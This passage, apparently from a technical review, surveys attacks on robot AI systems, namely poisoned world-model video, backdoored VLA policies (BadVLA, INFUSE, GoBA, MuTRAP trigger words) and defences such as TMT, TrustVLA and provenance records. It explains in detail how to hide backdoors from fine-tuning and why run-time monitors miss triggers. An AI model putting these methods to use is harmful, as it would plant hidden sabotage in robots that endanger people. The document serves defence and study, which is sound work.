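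They expect the last step to work because Zhou and colleagues' GoBA attack worked. But GoBA poisoned 10% of the training data, so the proportion of hijacked videos matters. If a fifth of a laboratory's synthetic episodes start from the supplier's frames, a 42% success rate would mean that about 8% of all the synthetic episodes show the attacker's task, while a 4% success rate would mean that less than 1% do. Even with 1% of the training data poisoned, Huang and colleagues seldom got the arm to complete the attacker's task.

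The successful videos also differ from ordinary poisoned demonstrations. In nearly all the successful videos with a cheese grater, the grater turned into a safe item, such as a steak, just before the arm reached it. Rathbun and colleagues counted these as successes because the same movements in the real scene would pick up the grater. Such a video shows an arm reaching for a grater and lifting a steak, and nobody has tested what a policy would learn from training on it.

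In many failed attacks, the model replaced the scene with another one or made the requested object appear in the gripper. Training on the resulting videos would not teach a policy the attacker's task, but it would probably make the policy worse.

### Whether the attacker can get the weights

The attacker needs the world model's weights to calculate the altered pixels. Rathbun and colleagues argue that builders will mostly use public models because training one is so expensive (Cosmos-Predict 2.5 required 4,096 H100 processors). A public NVIDIA recipe by Apte, Jin and Nanda takes this approach, using Cosmos-Predict 2.5 and an open dataset to generate robot episodes.

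But Apte and colleagues fine-tune the model before they generate anything, as does the DreamGen process, so the builder's weights differ from the public ones. The success rates in the table are for an attacker who has the builder's fine-tuned weights, because Rathbun and colleagues calculated their instruction attack against the same checkpoint they tested it on. Frames calculated for the public checkpoint might work less well. In the follow-up, Rathbun and colleagues say that the potential of attacks without access to the weights remains unknown.

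A supplier is better placed than most outsiders to attack the world model. If the builder fine-tunes on the supplier's recordings using a public recipe, the supplier can do the same and get an approximate copy of the model. Whether that copy is close enough for an attack is an open question. The supplier could also poison the fine-tuning data. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered a small share of the recorded outcomes in fine-tuning data, so that the world model learned false rules about what actions do. Agents that used the model for planning then did much worse on several simulated control tasks.

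Compression is another obstacle because it can erase small changes to pixels. In the follow-up, Rathbun and colleagues tested JPEG compression against an attack that makes Dino World Model mistake one state for another. Compression cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% or less when the attacker didn't account for it. Accounting for it brought the rate back to at least 90%.

### What inspection and filtering can catch

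A person checking the delivered dataset would see a robot doing the right task under a correct instruction, and the only clue would be changes in the colours. Rathbun and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible, but they also say they set relatively large limits on them and expect later attacks to need smaller ones. A reviewer who looks closely might therefore catch the present version, but should not count on doing so.

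Checking the generated videos is more promising, but the available filters are weak. Rathbun and colleagues found that Cosmos's guardrails, its built-in filters for unwanted output, did not block a direct instruction to pick up a handgun and missed the hijacked videos, even when the images were visibly degraded. Apte and colleagues use another model, Cosmos Reason 2, to judge whether the motion is physically plausible. This should remove some of the collapsed videos, but a video of the arm placing a fork on a plate is plausible even if the instruction named another object. The laboratory therefore also has to check that the arm handled the right object, and automatic checks for this are unreliable. When Rathbun and colleagues gave a vision-language model ten videos in which the arm picked up a fork, it labelled only one correctly.

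A physics simulator can reveal errors that are not visible in the video. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) describes a case where the world model showed a successful grasp, but the simulator showed that the gripper was in the wrong place and the task would fail. Replaying the estimated actions with the original objects should also reveal the cheese grater, if the laboratory has a simulated copy of the scene and the actions are accurate.

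World models can also be made harder to manipulate. In the follow-up, Rathbun and colleagues first showed that altered frames could make r2Dreamer prefer the attacker's plan to the correct one in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. They then used deliberately altered images to retrain the part of the model that turns images into internal states. This reduced the rate to between 7% and 15%. Retraining also helped Cosmos 3, but did not fully protect it.

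### A provenance record for every synthetic episode

If a laboratory learns that a supplier's frames are malicious, it has to find every episode generated from them, including those already in other people's datasets. A record that reads only "synthetic, made with Cosmos" is of little use for this because it doesn't identify the source frames. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, warn that one compromised generator can contaminate many policies that were never exposed to the original attack.

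A useful record for one episode might state that the starting image was frame 0 of episode 17 in a particular revision of the supplier's dataset, and give its hash. It would also contain the exact instruction, the world model's name and version, and the hash of the fine-tuned checkpoint. The inverse dynamics model needs a separate entry because it produced the actions. To generate the video again, the laboratory also needs the random seed and the sampling settings. *RoboProbe* (2026), a benchmark of robot world models, shows that recording these details is practical. It used seed 0 throughout and lists the number of steps, guidance strength (how closely the video must follow the instruction) and image size for each generator.

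Such a record would also let a laboratory count, for each supplier, how often the generated videos depart from their instructions, and look for outliers. The laboratory could then generate a suspicious episode again with a different world model. If the arm reaches for the fork with one model and the cheese with the other, the starting frame is worth inspecting, although ordinary model errors can produce the same result.

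Some current projects record part of this information. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for a model that scores robots' progress. The dataset includes the source episode, frame number, camera view and type of edit for every altered frame. This is close to what synthetic episodes need, but the frames train a scoring model, not a policy. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) describes software for conventional simulators that automatically records each run's scenario settings, software version, hardware and later processing steps. Neither project provides a robot-policy dataset with the full record for every generated episode.

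One synthetic episode can also involve several generators. *Grounded-Dreamer* placed simulated objects on photographs of a real background, made the result photorealistic with Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind's image model, and generated the movement with a fine-tuned video model. The record would have to cover each step, because an error or manipulation in the edited image passes into the video. If an image model runs only on its owner's servers, the laboratory cannot hash the weights, but it can record the model's name, the date and the request. It can also keep the edited image, so that the later steps remain reproducible even if the owner changes the model.

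## A backdoored base model that survives fine-tuning

Builders usually fine-tune the checkpoints they download, but a backdoor can survive this. Many reasonably hope that training on their own data will overwrite any backdoor, since clean training slowly weakened those in Souly and colleagues' language models. In a robot policy, however, fine-tuning changes some parts of the model far more than others, and an attacker who knows this can put the backdoor in the parts that change least.

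### An attack that fine-tuning weakens

*BadVLA* (2025) presents a backdoor aimed at companies that pay an outside service to train their model. The attacker first alters the layer that passes image features to the rest of the model, so that an image containing the trigger, such as a red mug, produces very different features from the same image without it. The attacker then freezes this layer and trains the other parts on clean data, so they learn to act only on normal features. When the trigger appears, these parts receive features unlike any in their training, and the arm drifts off course until the task fails. With the trigger in view, the poisoned OpenVLA models succeeded in at most 5% of LIBERO trials.

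*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a user fine-tunes the model on clean data, this backdoor has an average attack success rate of 31.7% on LIBERO. BadNet, an older method that pairs a fixed patch in the image with a harmful action, reached 7.8%.

Even at 31.7%, the backdoor is still a serious fault. Averaged over four sets of LIBERO tasks, the fine-tuned BadVLA model succeeded in 87.1% of trials without the trigger and 62.2% with it, so it failed more than a third of the time when the trigger object was in view.

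The figures in *BadVLA* are also much higher. Its poisoned models could not do any tasks from other LIBERO sets until they had further clean training. After that training, attack success on the three new sets averaged between 87.5% and 97.7%, depending on which set the model started from. The two papers use the same formula, so the conflict probably comes from differences in fine-tuning. BadVLA's recipe keeps the altered layer frozen during clean training. If the later fine-tuning also froze that layer, it did not change the part that held the backdoor. A user who trains every layer might remove more of the backdoor, but few users will know which of these situations they are in.

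### Hiding the backdoor where training changes least

Zhou, Wei and colleagues propose INFUSE, a backdoor attack designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacker has full control of the base model before release but none afterwards, and cannot see the user's data or interfere with the user's training.

The attacker starts by fine-tuning a clean model on several sets of tasks and measuring how far each part moves. The simplest of the three measures is the average change in a part's weights:

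$$D_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\left|\theta^{\text{after}}_{i,p}-\theta^{\text{before}}_{i,p}\right|$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of weights in part $i$, and $\theta_{i,p}$ is one of those weights. The second measure emphasizes weights that strongly affect the model's error. The third compares the part's output on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. INFUSE combines all three into one stability score.

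Fine-tuning changed OpenVLA's image encoder, its language model and the layer connecting them 100 to 1,000 times less than it changed the action head, which produces the movements, and the layer that reads the robot's joint positions. This is plausible because a new robot or task requires new movements, while objects such as cups look much the same from one workshop to another.

The attacker then freezes the parts that change a lot and trains only the stable ones on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. Zhou, Wei and colleagues used a blue mug as the trigger. They placed it in simulated scenes and recorded new demonstrations there, so the poisoned movements were smooth and physically possible.

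A comparison on LIBERO supports their explanation. After clean fine-tuning, attack success was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the stable parts of the model and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. Spreading the backdoor over the whole model gave 42.2%, presumably because it then relied partly on weights that fine-tuning changed.

### Results after clean fine-tuning

Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted the backdoor while training on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5, a newer relative of π0, on clean data from four other LIBERO sets. They fine-tuned a third model, SpatialVLA, on clean data from a different robot dataset, Bridge, and tested it in another simulator, SimplerEnv. In the physical test, a Franka arm running a version of OpenVLA knocked objects over, covered them with a towel and put them in a box.

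The success rates in the table are averages over the tasks in each test, and all the poisoned models had been through clean fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Normal model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
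| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

A user who tested the poisoned OpenVLA model without the mug would have little reason to suspect it. The poisoned π0.5 model lost about six percentage points of normal performance, which a careful user might notice if they had a clean model to compare it with.

Another team, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports an even stronger effect in *TrustVLA*. While developing a defence, they tested INFUSE models on the same four LIBERO sets. With the trigger present and no defence, the robot never completed its task in any set. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 92.6% to 98.0% of trials.

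### What the attack success rate measures

The attack success rate in the table isn't a simple count of trials. Zhou, Wei and colleagues took the formula from BadVLA:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{P_{\text{trigger}}}{N_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\cdot\frac{P_{\text{clean}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

$P$ is the poisoned model's success rate at the original task and $N$ is the normal model's. The first factor measures how much worse the poisoned model does than the normal one when the trigger is present. The second reduces the score if the poisoned model also does worse without the trigger, since users could notice that.

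On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four sets, the poisoned OpenVLA model succeeded in 2.0% of trials with the mug and 95.6% without it. The normal model's rates were 96.2% and 96.9%, so the mug by itself did almost no harm. The result is

$$\left(1-\frac{2.0}{96.2}\right)\times\frac{95.6}{96.9}\approx 0.979\times 0.987\approx 0.966$$

or 96.6%.

Because the formula uses ratios, an attack can score high even on a robot that often fails without it. On the Franka arm, the score of 79.8% corresponds to a fall in task success from 28.3% to 5.3%. As with the smolVLA arm, an operator could easily mistake the extra failures for poor training.

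The formula can also give an attack success rate above zero when the trigger does nothing. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues put the backdoor in the parts that change most, the resulting model succeeded in 76.0% of trials on another LIBERO set without the trigger and 77.5% with it. Its attack success rate was still 15.3%, because the model performed worse than the normal one with or without the trigger. Low scores such as BadVLA's 31.7% can therefore include some loss of performance that the trigger didn't cause.

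Most importantly, the formula measures whether the original task fails, not whether the robot obeys the attacker. In one Franka trial, the arm was told to knock over the leftmost water bottle. It did so when the mug was absent and failed when the mug was present. Failure is enough for sabotage, but it does not give the attacker control of the arm. A comparison of the arm's paths suggests that fine-tuning removes some of that control. When the mug was present, the poisoned base model moved the arm clearly away from its normal path. Fine-tuning on clean data partly corrected this deviation, but enough remained to make the task fail.

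### How much retraining a user would need

The results also depend on how a user fine-tunes. The main text of *Inject Once Survive Later* calls the users' training extensive but doesn't give the number of steps. The simulated tests of OpenVLA and π0.5 used only LIBERO, so the user's scenes resembled the attacker's. The SpatialVLA test is better evidence that the backdoor can survive a change of dataset.

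Many users will fine-tune only part of the model. The user who adapted SmolVLA to a mobile robot, for example, left most of its parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning does not overwrite a backdoor in frozen weights, although the retrained layers might respond to it differently. INFUSE's tests did not include SmolVLA, so it is unknown how well the attack would work on that model.

Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Zhou, Wei and colleagues compressed the camera images heavily, which reduced attack success on LIBERO from 95.3% to 87.5%, and added visual noise, which reduced it to 91.5%. A mug is still recognisable after either change. They also tried resetting modules based on changes in their weights, but attack success was still 90.4% after they had reset a fifth of the modules.

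### Five poisoned demonstrations and control of the training

INFUSE makes a robot fail at its task, whereas Huang and colleagues, who also retested GoBA and BackdoorVLA, designed an attack to make the robot complete a different task. They replaced five of 500 LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations with recordings in which the arm picks up a cup and puts it on a plate, whatever the instruction.

In ordinary training, so few examples have little influence, and the changes they call for often conflict with those from the clean data. *ATAAT* (2026), which proposes another VLA backdoor, attributes the failure of older poisoning methods to this conflict, known as gradient interference. Huang and colleagues deal with it in two steps:

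1. They keep the policy frozen and adjust the cup's surface pattern, size and position until the model attends to the cup and tends to move towards it.
2. They train two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Clean demonstrations update one adapter and poisoned demonstrations update the other, with a correction to limit harm to normal performance. They then merge both into the model's ordinary weights, so a user has no separate adapter to find and delete.

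On LIBERO-Spatial, the resulting model completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials with the cup in view and the original task in 95.2% of trials without it. Across four models and four sets of LIBERO tasks, the attack succeeded in 78.2% of triggered trials on average, compared with 15.5% for the best competing method.

Huang and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real AgileX PiPER arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task. When a blue cup was present, the arm put it on the plate in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed at the original task in 72 (90%). The 90% includes ordinary failures, since the same model failed in 40% of trials without the cup. The cup placements are better evidence of control, because nobody had told the arm to move the cup.

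Only someone who runs the training can send clean and poisoned data to different adapters and merge the results, so the full attack is a threat from model suppliers, not from a contributor who uploads five bad episodes. A data contributor might still be able to carry out part of it. The attacker's task succeeded in 68.8% of trials with the redesigned cup and a single adapter trained on the mixed data, but in only 20.4% with an unaltered cup and the full training method. Designing the cup requires the model's weights, which are often public. However, Huang and colleagues ran the training themselves in every case, so they have not shown that a contributor could do this to somebody else's model.

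They also measured how much clean fine-tuning helps:

| Clean fine-tuning | Original task, no trigger | Attacker's task, with trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

The first thousand steps removed nine percentage points, and the next four thousand removed only four more. Part of that decline is a general loss of skill, because success at the original task also fell. The test was fairly short compared with the 20,000 updates Huang and colleagues used to train the adapters, so longer clean training might remove more.

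### A trigger word in a robot's planner

Some robots use a language model to plan their steps and separate software to carry them out. The model often runs on a central server, and the robot's owner adapts it with a soft prompt, a short series of trained numbers that goes in front of each request. The model itself does not change. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) puts a backdoor in the soft prompt. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data, and has no access to the robot or the server.

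The researchers trained 64-token soft prompts for seven language models, using 5,000 examples of household tasks and usually poisoning 10% of the training data. They counted an attack as successful if the plan contained every harmful step the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded in 97.3% to 100% of triggered requests, depending on the model and the trigger word. Without a trigger, the models behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time.

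In a demonstration on a real mobile robot, the planner received the request "serve apple" followed by the invented word "herical". It had the robot find the apple, put it on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often the physical robot would succeed.

Several triggers can share one soft prompt, which lets an attacker switch words to avoid suspicion. Choosing the trigger words with a search program made accidental activation much less likely. With ten hand-picked triggers, other words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, but with ten words from the search, the figure was 2.5%. The least effective of 20 triggers chosen by the search still worked in 98.1% of cases.

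Al Nahian and colleagues also ran the plans for six ordinary tasks in a household simulator. For all five models they tested this way, average success without a trigger was slightly higher after the attack, but success on some individual tasks changed a lot. With Llama 2, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who kept results for each task could notice such a shift, although ordinary retraining might also cause one.

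A company could confirm that the large language model's hash matches the official version and still have a compromised planner. A provenance record therefore has to include the soft prompt and the data used to train it. But the harmful plan is readable text, so a program could block "cut hand" before it reaches the motors. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that VLA models can produce harmful movements without a plan that a person could inspect.

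### Who could release such a model

Most of these attacks require more than a few bad uploads. Guo and colleagues criticise earlier VLA backdoors for assuming access to the training pipeline. For INFUSE, the attacker could be a laboratory that publishes its own base model, an employee who alters the weights before release, or a stranger who adds the backdoor to a popular open model and uploads the result as an improved version. A signature could prove who published a checkpoint, but not that the publisher was honest.

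None of these papers reports a backdoored robot checkpoint in public use. Researchers made all the poisoned models described here for their own experiments. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such checkpoint exists, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary performance tests.

A provenance record would help most with altered copies. If an uploader says that a checkpoint is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA and names the exact original, anyone can compare the two sets of weights. INFUSE changes the parts that normal fine-tuning barely touches, so unusually large changes there would be a reason to investigate. The comparison is useless if the original was already poisoned, or if the attacker trained the base model and there is no clean version. A dishonest developer can also leave the poisoned demonstrations out of the list of training data.

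As with a poisoned dataset, records also help trace the affected models once someone finds a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, so everyone who adapted the base model needs a warning, including people who started from another user's fine-tuned version. If one developer in the chain did not name the base model, the owners of robots that use later versions may never hear of the problem.

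## Detecting and removing a backdoor in a robot policy

Fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place and an ordinary performance test may miss it, so a company also needs a way to detect it while the robot is running. Conventional safety monitors are of little use for this because they keep joint positions, speeds and forces within limits, and an arm can stay within those limits while inserting a battery the wrong way round.

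Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, demonstrated a backdoor on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the training data, so that the arm would drop a part while lifting it whenever an ordinary workshop object lay near the edge of the camera's view. The backdoor worked in eight to ten of ten runs, depending on the arm and the task. When the object was absent, the arms did their normal jobs about as often. Dropping a screw doesn't exceed any joint or torque limit, so checks on those limits wouldn't detect it.

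### Why detectors for image classifiers work poorly

Researchers built many existing backdoor detectors for image classifiers. A typical backdoor makes a classifier give the same label to any image that contains the trigger. STRIP, a well-known detector, makes altered copies of an image and measures how much the predicted labels vary. If they hardly vary, something in the image is probably determining the label regardless of the rest. Another detector, TeCo, damages the image in several ways and compares how much of each type of damage it takes to change the label.

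A backdoored robot policy has no fixed output label to look for. The right action depends on where the arm and the objects are, so the policy's output changes from moment to moment, just like a normal policy's. Each malicious action may also look normal. In GoBA, the arm approaches, grasps and carries the wrong object with the same movements it would use in any other task. In DropVLA, Xu and colleagues changed only the gripper command. Almost every pick-and-place task involves opening the gripper, so the command is wrong only in its timing.

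*TMT* includes adapted versions of both detectors. On tasks that were new to them, STRIP caught 4% of GoBA runs and TeCo caught 5.71%. STRIP scored a triggered run as more suspicious than a clean one about 94% of the time, but it missed most triggered runs because its alarm threshold came from other tasks. When STRIP had clean runs from every task, it caught 80.4% of GoBA runs, with false alarms on 3% of clean ones. Both detectors also have to run the policy repeatedly for each camera image, which took too long on a real robot.

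### TMT's two checks

TMT learns what the policy's internal values look like during normal operation and raises an alarm when they deviate. To set it up, a company needs access to those values and trusted runs of the policy in which the trigger is absent. The company does not need to know the trigger, see the original training data or have a clean copy of the model.

A VLA model turns its camera images and instruction into tokens, each a list of numbers that represents a patch of the image or a piece of text. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The model then returns a short series of actions, which the robot carries out before calling the model again.

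The first check looks at the tokens before they enter the stack. Let $X$ be the tokens for one call, $\varepsilon$ random noise and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. A small additional network $f$ receives the mixture

$$Z = (1-t)X + t\varepsilon$$

and learns to predict $\varepsilon - X$. It also receives $c$, the average of the tokens from the previous call. When the robot is working, the detector gives the network the tokens without noise ($t=0$). Because the noise averages to zero, the best prediction is then $-X$, and the suspicion score is

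$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the length of each. The score is close to zero when the network predicts well. In principle, a network could get a low score on everything by learning to reverse the sign of whatever it receives. The check therefore relies on the network being worse at unfamiliar tokens, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

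The second check looks at how the tokens change between layers. If $H_\ell$ stands for the tokens at layer $\ell$, another network learns to predict

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

from $H_\ell$, where $\sigma_\ell$ adjusts for the usual size of the changes at that layer. The score is the average of the largest prediction errors. A trigger may barely alter the incoming tokens but still send the model's later computation in an unusual direction, and this check can pick that up. The robot raises an alarm if either score exceeds a threshold set on separate clean runs.

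The second check monitors only one step between layers. TMT chooses that step after the first check flags a run on a familiar task and the errors between layers are unusual enough to confirm the flag. It selects the step with the largest deviation and monitors it from then on, including on new tasks. Nobody has to label the run as malicious, but the second check isn't ready until the trigger has appeared at least once on a familiar task.

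### How much TMT detected

The main test ran a variant of OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. The TMT team fitted the detector on three of the tasks and tested it on others. They also tried a version that used clean runs from all ten.

| Attack | New tasks: detected | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: first check alone | New tasks: second check alone | Familiar tasks: detected | Familiar tasks: false alarms |
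|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.57% | 83.43% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 73.6% | 100% | 1.25% |

BadVLA is easy to detect because its trigger produces features very different from normal ones. For GoBA and DropVLA, the second check accounts for nearly all detections on new tasks. A robot that has not yet had an incident would have almost no protection against GoBA on a new task, since the first check alone caught only 0.57% of triggered runs.

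The TMT paper describes its comparison with ten other detectors as post hoc, which suggests that the analysis was not fixed in advance. Choices made after seeing results tend to make a method look better than it is, so another group needs to repeat the comparison to check the ranking. In preliminary tests with GoBA on two other models, TMT detected 87.67% and 83.33% of triggered runs on new tasks and raised false alarms on less than 1% of clean runs.

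Detection speed also matters. On new tasks, the alarm came an average of 0.28 policy calls after GoBA's trigger appeared and 5.68 calls after DropVLA's. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with DropVLA, the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds, so an alarm several calls later would probably come after the object had fallen.

The team also tested a poisoned π0.5 model on a real WidowX AI arm, fitting the detector on two pick-and-place tasks and testing it on two more, with 30 runs per test task. In one demonstration, the arm was supposed to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife when an aubergine was on the table. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even 60 clean runs without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 5%. RND, a much simpler method that looks for unfamiliar robot states, also did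 equally well, although it had caught almost none of the GoBA runs in simulation on new tasks. The physical test was therefore probably too easy to separate good detectors from bad ones.

### What an alarm is worth

Triggers should be rare in normal use, and this greatly reduces the value of each alarm. Suppose the trigger is present in one run in 10,000. With TMT's figures for GoBA on new tasks, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

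$$\frac{0.8343 \times 0.0001}{0.8343 \times 0.0001 + 0.0857 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.00097$$

or about one in 1,000. A robot that does 200 runs a day would stop about 17 times a day for nothing and encounter the trigger once every 50 days. Its operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

With the figures for familiar tasks, about one alarm in 64 would be genuine, so a company should collect clean runs of every task it uses. The 0% false-alarm rate for DropVLA is uncertain because the published percentages fit a sample of about 250 clean runs. No false alarms in 250 runs is consistent with a true rate of 1.2%, and at that rate about one alarm in 160 would be genuine.

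These results depend on how often the trigger is assumed to appear. If a saboteur put it in front of the robot in one run in 100, about one in 11 GoBA alarms on new tasks would be genuine.

An unreliable alarm can also be useful to an operator if responding to it takes little effort. The arm could pause and save the camera images and the instruction. Someone could then repeat the task, removing unfamiliar objects from the scene one at a time. A backdoor should respond to its trigger repeatedly, so alarms that recur across tasks whenever one particular mug is present are much stronger evidence than a single alarm. The saved images would also help remove the backdoor.

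### Removing the trigger from the camera image

Some defences try to keep the robot working by erasing the trigger before the policy acts. In *TrustVLA*, Fu and colleagues describe one that needs a few clean runs in the robot's own surroundings and access to the model's internal values. It works in three steps:

1. It measures the model's uncertainty about each part of the image at each layer. In the poisoned models Fu and colleagues studied, a trigger made this uncertainty unusually uniform across the image.
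2. It finds small areas that receive more attention in the later layers and temporarily covers them, one candidate at a time. An area counts as the likely trigger only if covering it returns the suspicion score to normal.
3. It fills the area in to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the policy. If no small area explains the score, the system switches to a fail-safe state.

In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. It raised the robot's success rate with the trigger present from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%, depending on the attack and the tasks. On a real arm, where the trigger was a purple block, the poisoned model succeeded in 17 of 30 runs on one task and 28 of 30 on another without the block, but in only one of 30 on each task with it. TrustVLA raised the successes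 with the block to 15 and 24, recovering most of the lost performance.

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, presents Bera, which also repairs the image. Bera calculates the average and spread of the image tokens in clean, successful runs, then looks for tokens that are far from that average and also receive unusual attention in the deeper layers. A separately trained decoder redraws those parts of the image. The policy needs no retraining.

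Li, Fu and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with two VLA models and four tasks, such as grasping a drink can and shaking hands. Without a defence, a checkerboard trigger produced the unsafe action in 90% to 97% of trials. Bera reduced this to between 3% and 13%, and the robots' normal success rate fell by at most about three percentage points. Preventing the unsafe action did not always make the robot do the right thing. With one of the models, the robot did so in 74% of repaired trials on average.

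The test favoured Bera, because the checkerboard trigger covered a tenth of the view and 30% of the training data was poisoned. Bera did less well with a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene and is the kind of trigger a careful attacker would choose.

The TMT team's results suggest that TrustVLA may also be specialised. On new tasks, it caught every BadVLA run but only 18% of GoBA runs, and it raised false alarms on 50.86% of clean runs. It caught 0.4% of DropVLA runs. BadVLA and INFUSE mainly disrupt the robot's task, whereas GoBA produces purposeful behaviour, so the signs that Fu and colleagues found may be signs of disruption. The TMT team adapted and ran the rival method themselves, and its developers might have got better results from it. The TMT team also did not test INFUSE, which TrustVLA handled very well.

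Zhang and colleagues' defence is simpler. It assumes that the trigger lies away from the objects the robot is handling, so it erases suspicious areas only in that part of the image. With the trigger present, the arm completed its sorting task in all five runs. On a small onboard computer, the defence reduced output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes. But an attacker could evade it by putting the trigger on one of the handled objects. None of these image repairs would remove a trigger word from the instruction.

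### Removing the backdoor from the model

Erasing the trigger leaves the backdoor in the weights. TMT's purification method is meant to train it out without a clean model to copy. It starts with two copies of the poisoned policy, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that is trained to do what the teacher does when there is no trigger.

To collect training data, the TMT team ran two versions of each scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher saw only the clean version, but its actions controlled the arm in both, so the two sets of images stayed matched. The student then minimised

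$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \pi_\psi(o,u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o},u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\psi$ the student and $u$ the instruction, while $o$ and $\tilde{o}$ are the matching views without and with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behaviour. The second teaches the student to behave the same way when the trigger is in view.

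On LIBERO-10, success at the original task with the trigger present rose from almost zero to 92.2% for BadVLA, 94.8% for GoBA and 95.5% for DropVLA. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The TMT paper describes these results as preliminary.

The method needs observations containing the trigger, so somebody has to find the trigger first. Images saved after an alarm could provide a candidate, but the team did not test using them this way. Building matched scenes is also much easier in a simulator than on a workbench. The student learns to ignore only the triggers it has seen. Al Nahian and colleagues put up to 20 trigger words in one soft prompt, and if a robot policy also contained several triggers, removing one might leave the others.

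Defenses that don't need the trigger have done worse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned policy on three amounts of clean data. The attack still worked in three or four of five runs, and the arm never completed its task with the trigger present. Fu and colleagues reset parts of the model according to how much their weights had changed. This reduced INFUSE's average attack success rate from 100% to 60.1% but hardly affected BadVLA.

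A company cannot confirm that it has removed a backdoor just by testing the robot before deployment. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows that a backdoor can stay inactive under conditions the attacker chooses.

### Checking a written plan

If a language model plans the robot's steps, as in the MuTRAP attack, a defence can check the plan without looking inside the model. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge whether the plan is harmful. This method needs the plan as a list of actions, a description of the objects in the room, and a judge that the company trusts. It applies whether the harmful plan came from a backdoor, another kind of attack or an ordinary mistake.

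Harm can be hard to see in any single step. Pouring detergent into a glass is odd and emptying the glass into a coffee maker looks normal, but together they may poison someone. PROTEA therefore removes irrelevant objects from the description and checks one action at a time, recording what each one has changed.

Altaweel and colleagues built a test set from household plans in the VirtualHome simulator, adding harmful steps to some of them. They tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. When the models read the whole plan, at least 90% of the plans each one flagged were harmful, but they found between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans, depending on the model. Checking step by step helped the three weaker models find more harmful plans, but mostly added false alarms for the three stronger ones. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%.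 Some models flagged throwing away clean towels as harmful. A company should therefore test both methods with its chosen model.

The base-rate problem applies here too, because the test set deliberately included many harmful plans. In a home, where such plans are rare, a much larger share of the alarms would be false. Altaweel and colleagues also used a real robot, but only to show that it could carry out a harmful plan, throwing away medicine. PROTEA cannot protect a VLA model that produces no written plan.

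### Screening a dataset before training

It would be better to find the poisoned episodes before anyone trains on them. No published method appears to be designed to do this for robot datasets, though less prominent work may exist. Li, Fu and colleagues cite methods that look for poisoned samples by their unusual features, gradients or clusters, but these come from research on other kinds of models. Among defences for robot control, the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists PolicyCleanse, which it classes as detection and removal at the inference stage, after training.

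Simple checks would catch Bühler and Schutera's frozen episodes and probably DropVLA's poisoned ones too. For DropVLA, Xu and colleagues changed the recorded gripper command without re-recording the movement, so the video should still show the gripper holding the object after the command to open. A program could compare the video with the recorded commands.

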